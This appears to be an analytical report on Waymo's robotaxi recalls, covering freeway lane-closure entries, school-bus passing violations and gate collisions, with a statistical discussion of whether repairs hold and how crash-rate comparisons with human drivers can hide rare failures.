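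Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in every city on the day of the order, according to Kelety, and continued testing with a specialist behind the wheel. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* describes this as the second pause since the service began. Including the restrictions it imposed in April, Waymo had now limited freeway driving at least three times.

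On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. At the end of the month it was still working on a permanent remedy, according to Rivers, and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. Like the flood restrictions, this measure prevents the failure only by narrowing the operational design domain.

By a rough count, entries were no less frequent after the June remedy. Waymo listed 13 in about six months of freeway service before the May pause, or roughly two a month. The 11 in the autumn came within three and a half to four and a half months of the service's return, depending on which date is right, or two to three a month. The fleet may have met more closures in the second period, since Waymo had added Miami in May and Austin in September, so the failure rate per closure could have fallen. Only Waymo could calculate that rate.

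The entries also came in groups, with five on one day, seven on another and three on each of two others. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, so one confusing closure can cause errors in every car that reaches it. The 13 spring entries may represent only three or four different closures. This grouping makes the monthly rates less reliable, but it also shows how a single gap in a repair can affect many cars before anyone intervenes.

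Waymo attributes the latest recall to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times. If those circumstances differed from the ones in spring, the June remedy may have worked for the closures Waymo's engineers had studied. It would still fail the fourth premise, that a repair must cover closures they had not seen.

### Stopped school buses

In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributes the school-bus failures to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars already had separate features to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path.

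A change to prediction had altered the effect of a feature that engineers had not modified. Tests on other kinds of scene are meant to catch such side effects, but Waymo's pre-release tests evidently missed this one.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded in. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November they updated every affected car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over keeping out of the way. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, the last of them on 14 November, and reported no collisions. It filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles, in December.

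The fault explained only some of the incidents. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six cases that the city's schools had counted since May. Any that happened before September must have had another cause. In Austin, the school district had documented 19 cases by the time it wrote to Waymo on 20 November. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that in one Austin case, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car passed the bus.

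The district asked Waymo to stop operating within its boundaries during the hours when students get on and off school buses. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo refused the district's request, a district spokesperson told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

Waymo's school bus violations continued after the update. The Austin school district reported a 20th citation by 1 December and 23 incidents by late January, according to Education Week (2026). The Autopian's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Not Stopping For School Buses* gives a total of 24, based on footage from the buses' cameras.

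The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described one of these cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a bus stopped on a road in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

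The November update could not have prevented this violation, because the car stayed stopped until a person gave it the wrong answer. In this case, the corrective response of asking for help led to the violation. An invariant check that kept the car stopped whenever a stop arm was out might have prevented it, but only if the car could recognise the signals it was asking about.

Five human drivers also passed the bus, so people are a poor standard here. Waymo considered how often human drivers pass school buses when it decided on the recall. That comparison matters for judging overall safety, but a repair has to be judged by whether the car's own failures stop.

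On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the reported incidents it had identified came after the update. This seems to conflict with the Austin figures, in which at least 19 of 23 or 24 incidents had occurred by 20 November 2025. NHTSA doesn't give its total, but it must include many cases from other places or cases missing from the district's count. The period after the update was also much longer than the period before it, so most incidents could have occurred then even if the rate had dropped.

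Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that is right, later changes may have worked. The Austin district counted three more incidents in roughly six school weeks after 1 December. At that rate, the 20 or so school weeks between the end of March and early November would have produced about ten in Austin alone, so a period with none is unlikely to be luck. However, violations don't always lead to citations, and the first known case in September 2025 didn't lead to one.

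### Gates and chains

Waymo has had more success with a purely physical hazard. Its cars had sometimes driven into gates, chains strung across roads and similar barriers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes these collisions to how the software detected the barriers or responded to them. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions that occurred between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more between 28 February and 11 December 2024. None caused an injury.

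Waymo released a software update on 7 November 2024 and had installed it on the whole fleet by 26 December. The filing, dated 12 May 2025, lists no collision after that. At the earlier rate of about one a month, the fleet would have had about four in those four and a half months. If collisions happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of having none is

e^(−4.3) ≈ 1%

This is reasonable evidence that the repair helped, though Waymo claims only that the repair "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions, and it may not have listed every collision up to the filing date. Four and a half months is also a short period, given that the freeway remedy may have gone more than three months without a recorded failure before the October entries.

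The narrower school-bus repair may have held too. Waymo linked no citation to the original fault after the update reached the whole fleet, although it had less than a month of driving to judge from when it filed the recall. The hand-signal update, which Waymo completed on 6 November 2026, is too recent to judge.

The gate repair probably worked better than the freeway repair because a gate across the road is an obstacle whatever it looks like, while a closed lane may contain nothing solid to detect. Better detection of solid objects therefore helps with gates the engineers never saw. Three repairs are a small sample, but they fit the earlier evidence that learned models and checks handle blocked space better than scenes whose meaning is unfamiliar.

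### Crash rates and human drivers

Waymo usually answers criticism of particular failures with its overall crash record. By June 2026, its cars had driven 200 million miles without a person at the wheel, according to Webnews' *Robotaxi vietati autostrada California* (2026). In December 2025, Waymo claimed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians, according to NPR. By September 2026, it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers.

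A reduction of this kind compares two rates:

reduction = 1 − (C_w / M_w) / (C_h / M_h)

Waymo's cars can be compared with human drivers by the number of crashes per mile driven. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars had 4 serious crashes in 200 million miles, while human drivers on similar roads had 0.2 per million miles. Human drivers would then have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's cars would have had 90% fewer.

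The human crash rate, or *benchmark*, is harder to measure. A company can count its own miles and crashes, but researchers must estimate how far people drive and usually rely on police reports, which miss many minor crashes. Unless researchers correct for this, the human rate comes out too low and driverless cars look worse than they are. Serious injuries are more likely to be reported, so they allow a fairer comparison.

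The benchmark also has to cover similar roads. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a fleet that drives mainly in cities should not be compared with a benchmark that includes long freeway journeys. Weather, time of day and neighbourhood should match for the same reason. According to The Straits Times, Waymo says it uses statistically comparable benchmarks.

NPR notes that the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI both found support for the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. The falling rate suggests that the extra accidents came from extra driving, but it doesn't by itself show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

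Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, also claim to be safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times, but those claims don't show whether either company's repairs hold. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, which is too soon for any before-and-after comparison. Waymo's repair record can't show whether repairs hold at Tesla, Zoox or Chinese operators such as Baidu, because the companies use different software and procedures.

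### Why a low crash rate can hide a rare failure

Many serious mistakes never appear in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from the autumn lane entries or from the school-bus fault behind recall 25E084, so those failures could have doubled without changing its crash rate. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects to the company citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries in reply to complaints about school buses. He argues that a low average doesn't excuse a known danger to children that continued after at least two attempts to fix it.

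Even when a rare failure does cause crashes, the average may barely change. The overall crash rate is a sum over every kind of scene:

R = Σ eᵢ · qᵢ

Here eᵢ is how often the fleet meets scene i per million miles, and qᵢ is the chance that an encounter ends in a crash. Suppose a scene occurs once per million miles and 1% of encounters end in a serious crash. Over 200 million miles, it would add two crashes, raising the total in the invented example from 4 to 6 and lowering the reduction from 90% to 85%. The cars would still look much safer than human drivers overall, although they would be dangerous in that scene.

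A developer could instead count encounters with the scene itself. If the car has a probability p of failing each time, and the encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 200 encounters without a failure, p, the upper limit on the failure rate, is about 1.5%. A car that failed once in every 67 encounters would have a 5% chance of handling all 200 correctly. To lower p to 0.1%, the fleet would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If the scene occurs once per million miles, the fleet would have to drive 3 billion miles, which would take more than 17 years at the 3.3 million miles a week that Understanding AI's estimate implies.

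The real limit is often higher because encounters are not independent. If the 200 encounters came from 20 lane closures, each passed by ten cars with the same software, they might be worth little more than 20 separate tests, which would put the limit at about 14%. Encounters from before a software update count only if the update left the car's behaviour in that scene unchanged. The school-bus fault shows how hard it is to be sure of that, because Waymo introduced it by changing how its cars predicted what other road users would do.

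Developers can stage encounters instead of waiting for them, but the staged scenes may leave out whatever causes the failure on the road. In early December 2025, Hafezizadeh, an Austin school transport official, lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Afterwards, Waymo's cars had "another two or three violations", he told School Transportation News in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.
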